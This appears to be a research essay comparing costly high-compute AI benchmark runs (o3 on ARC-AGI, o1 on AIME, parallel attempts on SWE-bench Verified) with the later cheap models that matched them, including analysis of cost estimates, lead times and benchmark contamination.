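| Omni-MATH, GRPO | 256 | 69.1% | 63.9% | Yue and colleagues |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| AIME 2025, most weight on rarely solved problems | 256 | 53.3% | 63.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| Mathematics, with worked solutions from a teacher | 256 | – | up 9.8 points | Cai and colleagues |
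| Two-step search questions | 64 | 77% | 81% | Zhai and colleagues |
| Program specifications | 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% | *AuXSpec* |

The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that, with 256 attempts per problem, a small mathematics model trained with GRPO solved an average of 5.4% of problems that it had not solved before training, but no longer solved 6.3% that it had solved before. The two sides can draw different conclusions from this result by citing either the gains or the net loss.

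Whether an ability is new is also a matter of degree. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. If training raises that rate to one in ten, the problem looks newly solvable, even though the model could already solve it occasionally. The distinction between new and rare abilities matters less for the preview argument, because anyone who paid for 256 attempts would probably have seen no solution and so underestimated what the trained model could do.

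The expensive run gave an upper limit on later cheap performance in Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, but an underestimate in *AuXSpec*. Even the upper limit applies only to further reinforcement learning on the same starting model. A cheap model released two years later will often have had different pretraining or learned from a stronger teacher, and neither Yue and colleagues nor their critics measured a limit for such models.

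### Distillation

Yue and colleagues tested one distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made by training a small mathematics model on long reasoning chains from its much stronger R1. The distilled model solved clearly more problems than the original small model at every number of attempts. A version trained with reinforcement learning instead did not exceed the limit of what the small model could already solve with many attempts. Distillation can therefore give a cheap model solutions that it would almost never have found by sampling.

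The student's training still depends on which problems its teacher can solve. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects the mistakes of 7- and 8-billion-parameter students. When the teacher fails a problem, the method drops it from the training set. An expensive run could let the teacher solve some of these problems, so they would stay in the set.

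Training a model to imitate demonstrations can also take abilities away. Zhai and colleagues trained a second version of their search agent to copy 200 expert demonstrations, on the same problems they had used for reinforcement learning. On the two-step questions, it solved 73 out of 100 within 64 attempts, down from 77 for the starting model. It solved three questions that the starting model had missed, but failed on seven that the starting model had solved. On mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, it solved 89 out of 100, up from 84. The demonstrations came from annotated answers rather than a stronger model, so this is only indirect evidence about distillation.

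Student models with the same benchmark score can differ in ways that the benchmark misses. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) trained small students on correct solutions, with each student learning from one of three 32-billion-parameter teachers. The students scored about the same on MATH-500. But when given misleading reasoning to continue from, the students of one teacher, AM-Thinking, recovered significantly less often than the others. AM-Thinking had the same weakness, and its students picked it up even though they had seen only its correct solutions.

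This matters for the ability version of the preview argument because a buyer who compared these students by price and MATH-500 score would have thought them interchangeable. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that many evaluations rest on the same mistaken assumption, that a student which matches its teacher's main score has kept the ability behind it. The paper cites earlier work in which students differed from their teachers in other ways, including how well their confidence matched their accuracy and when they refused requests.

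*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined problems that some students had solved before distillation but failed afterwards. On reasoning tasks, these students often reached a correct intermediate answer, then checked it unnecessarily and changed it to a wrong one. When the teachers continued from the same text, they stayed correct 89–95% of the time. The students had learned to check their answers without learning when to stop. The paper selected these cases because distillation had failed, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

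*aiXamine* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect distilled students to be brittle. A student trained only on its teacher's text never practises continuing from its own mistakes and becomes too certain of each next word, so a small change in the question could produce a very different answer. Training the student on its own attempts, with the teacher correcting them, should reduce the problem. The argument covers one type of distillation and doesn't measure how much accuracy the students lose.

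Unfamiliar problems would best test whether a cheap copy is more brittle than its teacher, but there is little evidence on them. In *Failure Profiling*, the new method had the highest average accuracy across two standard mathematics sets and three sets unlike the training data. That result compares the method only with other ways of distilling. To test brittleness, researchers would have to give the teacher and the student the same familiar and unfamiliar problems and compare how far each one's score drops. If the student matched its teacher on the familiar problems but dropped further on the unfamiliar ones, that would fit the argument's claim about scores and contradict its claim about ability.

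### Why commercial models may differ

Most of these experiments used little training and models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues' training run, for example, made 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass, or roughly 1.2 million attempts in total. They cautioned that the results might not hold for larger models or more varied training data. *AuXSpec* hints that they might not, but it used a larger model and a different task, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

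The attempts were also short. Chen and colleagues allowed at most 3,072 tokens in training, while agents in recent evaluations have been allowed millions of tokens per task. An experiment that turns 256 short, separate attempts into one does not show whether training can compress a long session, in which each step builds on the last.

Almost all the tasks were in mathematics or programming, where a program can reward the right attempts. Even the search agent had a known answer for every question and only ten paragraphs to search. The experiments also ended when training did, and most used a single starting model. They can therefore show that training can turn many attempts into one, but not how many months this takes in the market or what users pay for the result.

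## The o3 run on ARC-AGI-1 and what its score cost later

OpenAI's o3 test of December 2024 can show how long the market takes to make an expensive result cheap, which the experiments with small open models could not, because ARC Prize recorded both the score and the spending, and later models attempted the same puzzles.

### The puzzles and the two settings

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none needs language or specialist knowledge. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

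The example pairs also serve as a partial verifier, because any rule that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. A rule that reproduces them may still fail on the new grid.

ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which it does not publish but does show to commercial models during tests.

| Setting | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
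| 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 | 1.3 | $27 |
| 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million | 13.8 | $4,560 |

The larger setting used 170 times as many tokens but took only about 11 times as long, so much of the extra work must have run in parallel. It raised the score by 12 points. On 400 public puzzles, increasing the number of samples to 1,024 raised the score by 9 points.

For the 100 semi-private puzzles, the extra samples cost about $453,000, or $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. Most of that money went to puzzles that o3 could already solve with six samples. If ARC Prize had known which 24 or so puzzles were still unsolved, it could have run the larger setting on those alone for about a quarter of the price.

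Programs built specifically for these puzzles could already nearly match this score at low cost. In the same post, ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of low-cost entries to its programming competition could reach 81% on another private set. The o3 run was therefore a preview only of what a general model would do.

### The same puzzles in 2025 and 2026

The first follow-up, a model called o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, scored lower than the model tested four months earlier. It scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The medium-effort score was 23 points below even the December model's score in the six-sample setting. At high effort, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model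 from the one tested in December. It had less inference compute available, was tuned for chat and other products, and had no direct training on ARC puzzles.

Progress was quicker after that. By August, GPT-5 scored 65.7% at $0.51 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. In October, GPT-5 Pro scored 70.2%, 4.5 points higher, but cost about nine times as much, at $4.78 a puzzle.

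During 2025, better software and better models each lowered the cost of scoring about as well as o3 had with six samples. A system by E. Pang had an existing language model write candidate rules as Python programs, test them on the example pairs and save useful pieces in a library for later puzzles. It scored 77.1% at an estimated $2.56, about a tenth of what o3's six samples cost, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). In November, Google's newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% at $0.49 without any such system, according to a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The same comment reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, scored 87.5% at a presumed cost of $44, the same score as o3's larger setting.

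Three weeks later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64. Willison (2025) quotes ARC Prize's announcement of the result in *GPT-5.2*, a post on his software blog. In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz covers in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Later models had almost no room to improve. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists that model at 97.5% in July.

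| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 (estimate) |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimate) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 70.2% | $4.78 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | $44 (presumed) |
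| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

With only 100 puzzles, small differences in this table mean little. The three-point gap between o3's larger setting and GPT-5.2 Pro is about one standard error, but the ten-point gap between o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to attribute to chance.

### Ord's forecast

In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord's best guess was that AI systems would beat o3's 88% at human-level cost in less than six years. GPT-5.2 Pro beat the score within a year, but it cost more than double the $5 ARC Prize had paid people and almost four times the $3 Ord used. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the score at about a sixth of Ord's $3.

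The forecast was correct but much too cautious. Ord's reasoning pointed to about five years, and it took little more than one. He assumed that costs would fall fourfold a year, mostly from better algorithms, which would still have left a $3,000 puzzle at about $750 after a year. The lead-time formula would also have overestimated the wait, giving about three years for a 900-fold premium even with prices falling tenfold a year.

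Part of the explanation is in Ord's own essay. His forecast assumed a constant yearly saving, which shifts the whole curve of score against spending to the left. But he also wrote that a higher plateau or a steeper slope would be much better progress than a shift to the left. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 98% looks more like a higher plateau.

The difference matters a great deal when the curve is nearly flat, as o3's was. Between its two settings, o3 gained only about 5 points for each tenfold increase in spending. A new model that scored 5 points more than o3 at every budget would reach any given score for a tenth of the price, even if tokens were no cheaper and answers no shorter. A second such improvement would cut the price to a hundredth. An expensive run on the flat part of its curve will therefore look further ahead of its time than it is, because its last few points cost so much.

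ARC Prize's comparison of the six-sample setting with a person gave a cost premium of about 5, which implied a wait of around a year. That turned out about right. Ord's comparison used the expensive setting and gave a wait several times too long. One benchmark is not enough to establish a rule, but this result gives forecasters a reason to distrust long lead times when the extra spending raised the score by only a few points.

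### The claim of a 390-fold fall in one year

In its announcement about GPT-5.2 Pro, ARC Prize compared the new price of $11.64 with an estimated $4,500 for o3 and called the difference "a ~390X efficiency improvement in one year". The claim depends on that estimate, which ARC Prize made by multiplying the number of tokens by another model's price because OpenAI did not sell the o3 preview.

ARC Prize has changed that price twice. The original estimate for the larger setting was about $3,000 a puzzle. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive reasoning model, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the new figure could be $30,000. The six-sample setting rose to about $200, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. On 10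 December 2025, the day before Willison's post, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's $80 per million tokens, which gives the present $4,560 for the larger setting. One row of its table, for the six-sample test on public puzzles, still implies about $600 per million tokens, so it seems to have missed the last update.

The token count is the more reliable figure, and we can use it to make the comparison at any price per token. Willison gives list prices for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which provide two alternatives.

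| Price per million tokens | Model with that price | o3, 1,024 samples | Ratio to GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 | o3, 6 samples | Ratio to Gemini 3 Pro at $0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | GPT-5.2 | $798 | 69x | $4.69 | 10x |
| $80 | o3-pro | $4,560 | 392x | $26.80 | 54x |
| $168 | GPT-5.2 Pro | $9,576 | 823x | $56 | 114x |
| $600 | o1-pro | $34,200 | 2,938x | $201 | 408x |

The headline figure could have been between 69 and about 2,900, depending on which model's price ARC Prize chose. o3-pro is a reasonable choice because it was the most compute-heavy version of o3 that OpenAI later sold, but its price doesn't measure what the preview cost to run.

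A second problem is that most of the drop from $4,560 to $11.64 comes from taking fewer samples. Cutting o3's samples from 1,024 to six lowers the cost by a factor of 170, and anyone could have done that in December 2024 with the same model. Switching from o3 with six samples to GPT-5.2 Pro lowers it by a further factor of only 2.3. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, concludes on similar grounds that the reduction probably came largely from less parallel sampling, not from fundamentally more efficient reasoning.

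This arithmetic is right, but it understates what changed. The score falls 12 points in the first step and rises 15 in the second. In 2024, nobody could cut the number of samples and keep the score, but by the end of 2025 they could, because a newer model could reach that score without a thousand samples.

Comparing equal scores avoids the problem. Eleven months after o3's six-sample result, Gemini 3 Pro came within a point of that score at one fifty-fourth of the estimated price. Neither result relied on a thousand samples. Even if the o3 tokens had cost only $14 per million, the price would have fallen tenfold. At a score of 87.5%, Deep Think's presumed price of $44 is about a hundredth of the o3 estimate. These comparisons suggest that the price of a fixed score on this one benchmark fell between tenfold and a hundredfold in under a year. That is slower than the headline figure, but faster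 than most forecasters assumed and faster than the average rates in statistical studies of prices.

The newer models' token counts may also leave out some of the sampling. GPT-5.2 Pro costs 12 times as much per token as GPT-5.2, possibly because it does extra work in parallel and OpenAI charges for that work through the price per token instead of the token count. At $168 per million output tokens, $11.64 buys at most about 69,000, a fifth of what o3 used with six samples.

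Long reasoning is still wasteful on easy puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe one that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think solved with 138,000.

### Training on the puzzles

It is harder to establish whether the cheap models have the ability that o3 showed than to compare their scores, because developers had trained o3, and probably its successors, on puzzles like those in the benchmark.

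OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many points the training added. The released o3 had no such direct training and scored much lower, but it also had less compute, so it is unclear how much each difference lowered the score.

The later models had at least as much opportunity to learn the format. According to a December review by ARC Prize (2025), the four leading laboratories (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI) all began reporting ARC-AGI results with their model releases during 2025, which gave them a reason to improve their scores. ARC Prize found more direct evidence while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. Its prompts contain grids of bare numbers and mention neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green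 (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those numbers in ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. They believe that models now overfit both ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, meaning that the models have learned the style of puzzle too closely for their scores to reflect general reasoning. They could not tell whether laboratories had done this on purpose, or how many points it had added to the scores.

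This kind of familiarity would make the price fall faster on ARC-AGI-1 than on tasks no lab had trained for. It is only weak evidence that the cheap models are worse than the expensive o3 preview, which had also been trained on the puzzles.

### Harder puzzles and a new format

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, keeps ARC-AGI-1's format but uses more complex rules. It is a useful check because the costly run did badly on it. Data Phoenix gives an estimate of 4% for o3's six-sample setting, and the released o3 scored 2.9% at $2.52 a puzzle.

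By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54% by wrapping Gemini 3 Pro in software that repeatedly generated and checked solutions. This raised the score by 23 points and the cost about 38 times, from $0.81 to about $31 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro matched that score the same month, with 54.2% at $15.72. Within months, GPT-5.5 reportedly reached 85% at $1.87, which was 31 points higher than Poetiq's run at about a seventeenth of the price. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026.

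These prices are better evidence than the 390-fold claim because developers sold these models, so ARC Prize didn't have to use another product's price. Cheap models can also now do far more than match o3's old score. They solve most of the puzzles in a set where the o3 preview would have solved about one in 25. But Chollet and colleagues' concern about overfitting applies here too, because the public and hidden puzzles are similar.

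For ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, ARC Prize replaced the grids-and-examples format with unfamiliar game-like environments. A model has to explore each environment, find out what its actions do and infer the goal. The skill behind the cheap scores on the older sets did not carry over at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In some environments the models worked out what a single action did but drew the wrong general rule from it, and in others they mistook the environment for a game they knew from training.

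That result limits what we should infer from a high ARC-AGI-1 score, however much the score cost. It does not directly test the ability version of the preview argument, because the o3 preview never attempted ARC-AGI-3 and might well have scored zero. Only OpenAI could still make a direct comparison by running the o3 preview on new puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 now has expensive results whose later cost can be tracked. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a test that cost about $26,000 in total, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model scored 99.9% for about $19,000 when it ran in different software. The first set-up carried forward only the notes that the model chose to keep, while the second preserved its reasoning from step to step and condensed long sessions, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The more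 expensive test had the lower score, so anyone who starts a forecast from the $26,000 figure will mistake the cost of less suitable software for the cost of the ability.

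## Costly runs in mathematics and programming, followed forward

The price of reaching o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell unusually fast, but that benchmark might be an exception. Between September 2024 and December 2025, developers also published high-budget scores in school mathematics contests, programming contests and software repair. In each area, an ordinary model later did as well with one attempt per problem. "Ordinary" means that anyone could buy or download the model and use it at that setting, even if it thinks for a long time before answering.

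### o1 on the 2024 AIME

The scores to match, from September 2024, are o1's 83% with a 64-sample vote and 93% with 1,000 samples, up from 74% with one.

Less than five months later, a smaller model called o3-mini beat the 64-sample vote with a single attempt, though the margin is unclear. The launch chart that OpenAI (2025) published on 31 January gives 83.6% at high effort, only 0.3 points above o1's vote. A later OpenAI chart gives 87.3%, and *AgentMath* (2025) lists that figure among the scores without tools.

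o4-mini followed on 16 April 2025, seven months after o1. *AgentMath* lists it at 93.4% without tools, about the same as o1 with 1,000 samples. In the launch post for o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) warned against comparing scores with and without a Python interpreter, which makes AIME easier, so this comparison uses scores without one.

OpenAI did not publish token counts for these runs, so the cost ratios are rough. The Decoder reports that o3-mini's price per token was 93% below o1's, or about one-fourteenth of it. If both models used the same number of tokens per answer, o1's 64 samples cost about 900 times as much as o3-mini's one. o4-mini launched at o3-mini's price, so on the same assumption o1's 1,000 samples cost about 14,000 times as much as one from o4-mini. At high effort, o3-mini may have used more tokens per answer than o1, but even ten times as many would only reduce the first ratio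 to about 90.

With prices falling tenfold a year, the lead-time formula would have predicted about three years for the first match and four for the second. The first took five months and the second took seven. The formula overestimated the wait because o1 gained only about 6 points for each tenfold increase in samples. It overestimated the wait for o3 on ARC-AGI-1 for much the same reason.

The cheap models still use a lot of inference compute, but in one long chain of reasoning. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, scored 42.1% on AIME 2024 at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.1% at high. At low effort, it did much worse than a single attempt by o1.

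AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and they had been public for months before any of these models came out. The 2025 contest is a better test because it took place in February, just after o3-mini's release. o3-mini scored about 86% on it, almost the same as on the older problems, so its AIME 2024 score probably didn't come from memorising answers. OpenAI didn't publish a 64-sample score for o1 on the 2025 problems, so we can't tell whether o3-mini would still have matched it.

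Harder problems separate models that look similar on AIME. o3-mini and o4-mini were 6 points apart on AIME 2024, but *AgentMath* lists them at 53% and 83% on problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. Models with similar scores near the maximum on a test can still differ greatly in ability.

A match in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. gpt-oss-20b came within a point of o1's 1,000-sample score on AIME 2024, but on the science questions of GPQA Diamond it scored 71.5%, about 6 points below a single attempt by o1. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1%, which beats both o1's single attempt and its 64-sample vote. Small models may have more trouble with GPQA because it depends more on knowledge, which takes parameters to store.

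### Gold medals in programming

At the 2024 informatics olympiad, o1-ioi, the programming version of o1, passed the gold-medal threshold of about 360 points with 10,000 submissions per problem, but not with 50. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, an OpenAI report from February 2025, explains how the system chose its 50 submissions.

For each subtask of an olympiad problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. It then generated 256 test inputs and grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. It ranked the groups using a trained grader and the test results, and submitted the best programs from the top groups. This selection process scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 programs chosen at random. Submitting every program raised the score to 362, because the selection process had missed many correct ones.

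OpenAI later gave the same problems to a version of o3, which scored 396 points with 50 submissions. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem and used a much simpler selection rule, submitting the 50 that had taken the most compute to write.

This is only a partial match. The number of submissions fell 200-fold and the number of programs at least tenfold, but o3 still needed about a thousand attempts per problem. OpenAI also used an internal version of o3 that customers could not buy.

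The change from o1-ioi to o3 shows how a model can learn to do work that an expensive system used to do around it. On problems where answers are hard to check, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of the fast program intended for submission. OpenAI's engineers had built similar testing into o1-ioi by hand, whereas o3 learned the technique through reinforcement learning.

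Ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, give a cleaner comparison. o1-ioi was rated 1,807 without its selection system and 2,214 with it. o3-mini fell short of the higher rating in January 2025, reaching 2,073. In August, eleven months after OpenAI announced o1-ioi, gpt-oss-20b reached 2,230 without tools. OpenAI may have used different contests to rate o1-ioi and gpt-oss-20b, so the 16-point difference is best treated as a tie.

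In December 2023, DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million programs per problem, picked ten to submit, and did better than about 85% of Codeforces competitors. About nine months later, in September 2024, o1 did better than 89% without sampling on anything like that scale. The difference in cost was much smaller than a million to one, though, because o1 wrote a long chain of thought for each program.

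Researchers were still using heavy sampling on olympiad problems in 2026. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that Nvidia's open model of that name scored 439 points on the 2025 problems, which is gold-medal level. The system made up to 2,000 attempts at each subtask, in rounds of 40, and used the results of earlier rounds to improve later ones. With 5,000 attempts, it could reach 508 points. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, the model solved 10 of the 12 problems with up to 1,000 programs for each. Eight of the ten took no more than 100 submissions.

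The problems were new, and an attempt by an open model may cost far less than one by o1-ioi, so the total cost could have fallen a lot. But eighteen months after o1-ioi's result, a gold medal still took thousands of attempts.

The gold-medal run at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which Brown says a system worked for hours, is harder to compare with later, cheaper models. Contestants write proofs, so a later model's score depends on who grades the proofs and how strictly. OpenAI also gave no cost per problem when it announced the result, so there is no figure to compare with a cheaper model's price.

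### Parallel attempts at software repair

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from real software projects. OpenAI selected them by having three engineers review each candidate. As with SWE-bench Lite, a fix counts if it passes hidden tests. Anthropic has published two scores on the benchmark for each of several models, one for ordinary use and one for a high-compute setting.

For the high-compute score, the model makes several attempts at each issue. Anthropic discards any that break the project's visible tests, and a scoring model picks the best of the rest. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, the method uses no information from the hidden tests. A customer could therefore use it on new software, whereas o1-ioi's 10,000 submissions relied on the contest's own marking.

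In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% in ordinary use and 70.3% with parallel attempts, according to *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*. Three months later, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% in ordinary use at the same price per token. Anthropic had tested the older model on only 489 of the 500 issues, but solving the other 11 would have raised its score with parallel attempts to only 71.0%, still below Claude Sonnet 4's score.

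Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made. CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, generated ten candidate fixes per issue. If Anthropic made a similar number of attempts, the cost premium was about 10, and the lead-time formula predicts a wait of 1.0 to 1.4 years.

Few customers would have paid even that premium in early 2025. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* says the company stopped working on such methods because the extra cost was unrealistic for everyday use. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* criticises Anthropic for reporting scores from a version that users could not access. That is a fair criticism of how the product was described, but the score was accurate as a preview, since users could get a better one within three months at the old price.

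Later scores from parallel attempts took longer to match in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% with parallel attempts in May 2025. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% in November, six months later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% in ordinary use and 82.0% with parallel attempts, according to Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, and the best ordinary scores on the There's AI For That list stayed just under 81% until Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April 2026.

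Better agent software can let a later, cheaper run match an earlier, expensive one even if the model has not improved. o3-mini fixed 39% of issues with an open-source agent and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its software in February 2026. The comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 is fairly safe from this problem, because Anthropic gave the newer model a simpler set of tools.

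### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and they found material faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests rejected working fixes that didn't use a particular implementation, and others checked for features that the issue description didn't mention.

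Those 82 issues make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, so it passed at least 20 of them. A model can sometimes guess what a faulty test requires, but it may also have seen the answer in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 issues that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the later software release that had introduced the option.

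OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies, and each could reproduce fixes or details of the issues that should not have been available to it. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Its score exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's high-compute score by only 0.7 points, or three or four issues, and memorization alone could account for that difference.

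The audit does not show how many points any model gained from memory, and the costly runs may have benefited too. But later models have had more chance to see the solutions, so the measured lead times on this benchmark are probably too short. Memorization would affect the 2025 and 2026 matches near 80% most, because so many of the issues still unsolved at that level are faulty, whereas a model at 70% could still improve by solving sound ones.

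OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

### Tokens and money on FrontierMath

In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score of about 27% with 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold.

The bill is the number of tokens multiplied by the price of each. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini* gives o3-mini's output price as $4.40 per million tokens, which was also o4-mini's. GPT-5.2 cost $14 per million, or 3.2 times as much. The two bills therefore come to about $189 and $70:

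saving in money = saving in tokens / rise in price per token = 8.6 / 3.2 = 2.7.

GPT-5.2 could reach the score with fewer tokens, but OpenAI charged more for each one. Part of the higher price probably reflects a larger model that takes more compute to run, and part may be profit. OpenAI has not published the sizes of the two models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase comes from each.

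At the same rate, a 2.7-fold cost saving in eight months would be about 4.4-fold over a year, while the saving in tokens would be about 25-fold. A forecaster who counted only tokens would therefore expect prices to fall far too quickly. On AIME, a forecaster who counted only samples would underestimate the saving, because o3-mini replaced 64 samples with one and was also cheaper per token.

o4-mini's result was not a costly run in the usual sense, since any customer could choose its high-effort setting. GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort. The comparison is therefore between the expensive end of an older small model's range and the cheap end of a newer model's.

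The starting date is also uncertain. In January 2025, OpenAI reported a provisional score of over 32% for o3-mini with a Python tool, which is higher than Epoch AI's figure for the newer o4-mini. OpenAI and Epoch AI ran their own tests, so the two scores may not be comparable, and a lead time should be measured using scores from only one of them.

### What the table leaves out

Other developers' models may have matched some of these scores sooner, which would shorten the lead times below. The cost ratios use list prices and, for AIME, assume equally long answers.

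| Costly run | Budget | Score | Ordinary model that matched it | Lead time | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME 2024 (September 2024) | 64 samples | 83% | o3-mini, 84% or 87% | 5 months | about 900 |
| o1, AIME 2024 (September 2024) | 1,000 samples | 93% | o4-mini, 93% | 7 months | about 14,000 |
| o1-ioi, 2024 informatics olympiad (September 2024) | 10,000 submissions per problem | 362 points | None with one attempt; o3 scored 396 with 1,024 samples | – | Unknown |
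| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified (February 2025) | Parallel attempts | 70.3% | Claude Sonnet 4, 72.7% | 3 months | Roughly the number of attempts |
| o4-mini, FrontierMath (April 2025) | 43 million tokens in total | 27% | GPT-5.2, 27% | 8 months | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-bench Verified (May 2025) | Parallel attempts | 80.2% | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | 6 months | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified (September 2025) | Parallel attempts | 82.0% | Claude Opus 4.7, 87.6% | 6.5 months | Unknown |

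Ordinary models matched six of the seven runs within eight months, faster than the one to two years in the preview argument. Lead time had little to do with the size of the cost difference. The cost of one result fell by a factor of about 14,000 in seven months, while the cost of another took eight months to fall by a factor of 2.7.

The size of the gain from the extra budget may be a better guide to whether a costly run is later matched in one attempt. In the Claude runs, parallel attempts added between 5 and 8 points to a score that was already above 60%. On AIME, 1,000 samples added 19 points to a score of 74%. At the informatics olympiad, the extra submissions raised the score by 70%, from 213 points to 362, and this is the only run that has not been matched in one attempt. One exception is weak evidence, but we would expect it if costly runs are easiest to match when the ordinary model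 was already close.

Leaving out the exception would make the record look better than it is. Suppose developers publish ten costly runs on the same day. Cheap models match four of them after six months, and the other six are still unmatched after two years. The average lead time of the matched runs is six months, but a typical run takes more than two years to match. To avoid this mistake, a forecaster has to list every costly run when it is published and record the lead time of each unmatched run as longer than the time elapsed so far.

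A table of successes compiled in February 2026 would have left out Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 82.0% had gone nearly five months without a match on the list of published scores. It would have included the matches for earlier Claude models, which took three and six months.

Lead times are also likely to be shorter for the benchmarks on which developers publish costly runs than for work that no one has turned into a benchmark. Developers and their competitors are already trying to improve on these benchmarks, and most have answers that a program can check, so training can reward success directly.

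## Statistical studies of the price of a fixed score

Developers choose which costly runs to publish, so a handful of matched runs can't show how fast prices usually fall. Several research groups have estimated a general rate from the prices and scores of many models. Their estimates of how much the price of a fixed score falls each year range from a factor of less than 2 to a factor of about 900.

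### Building a price series

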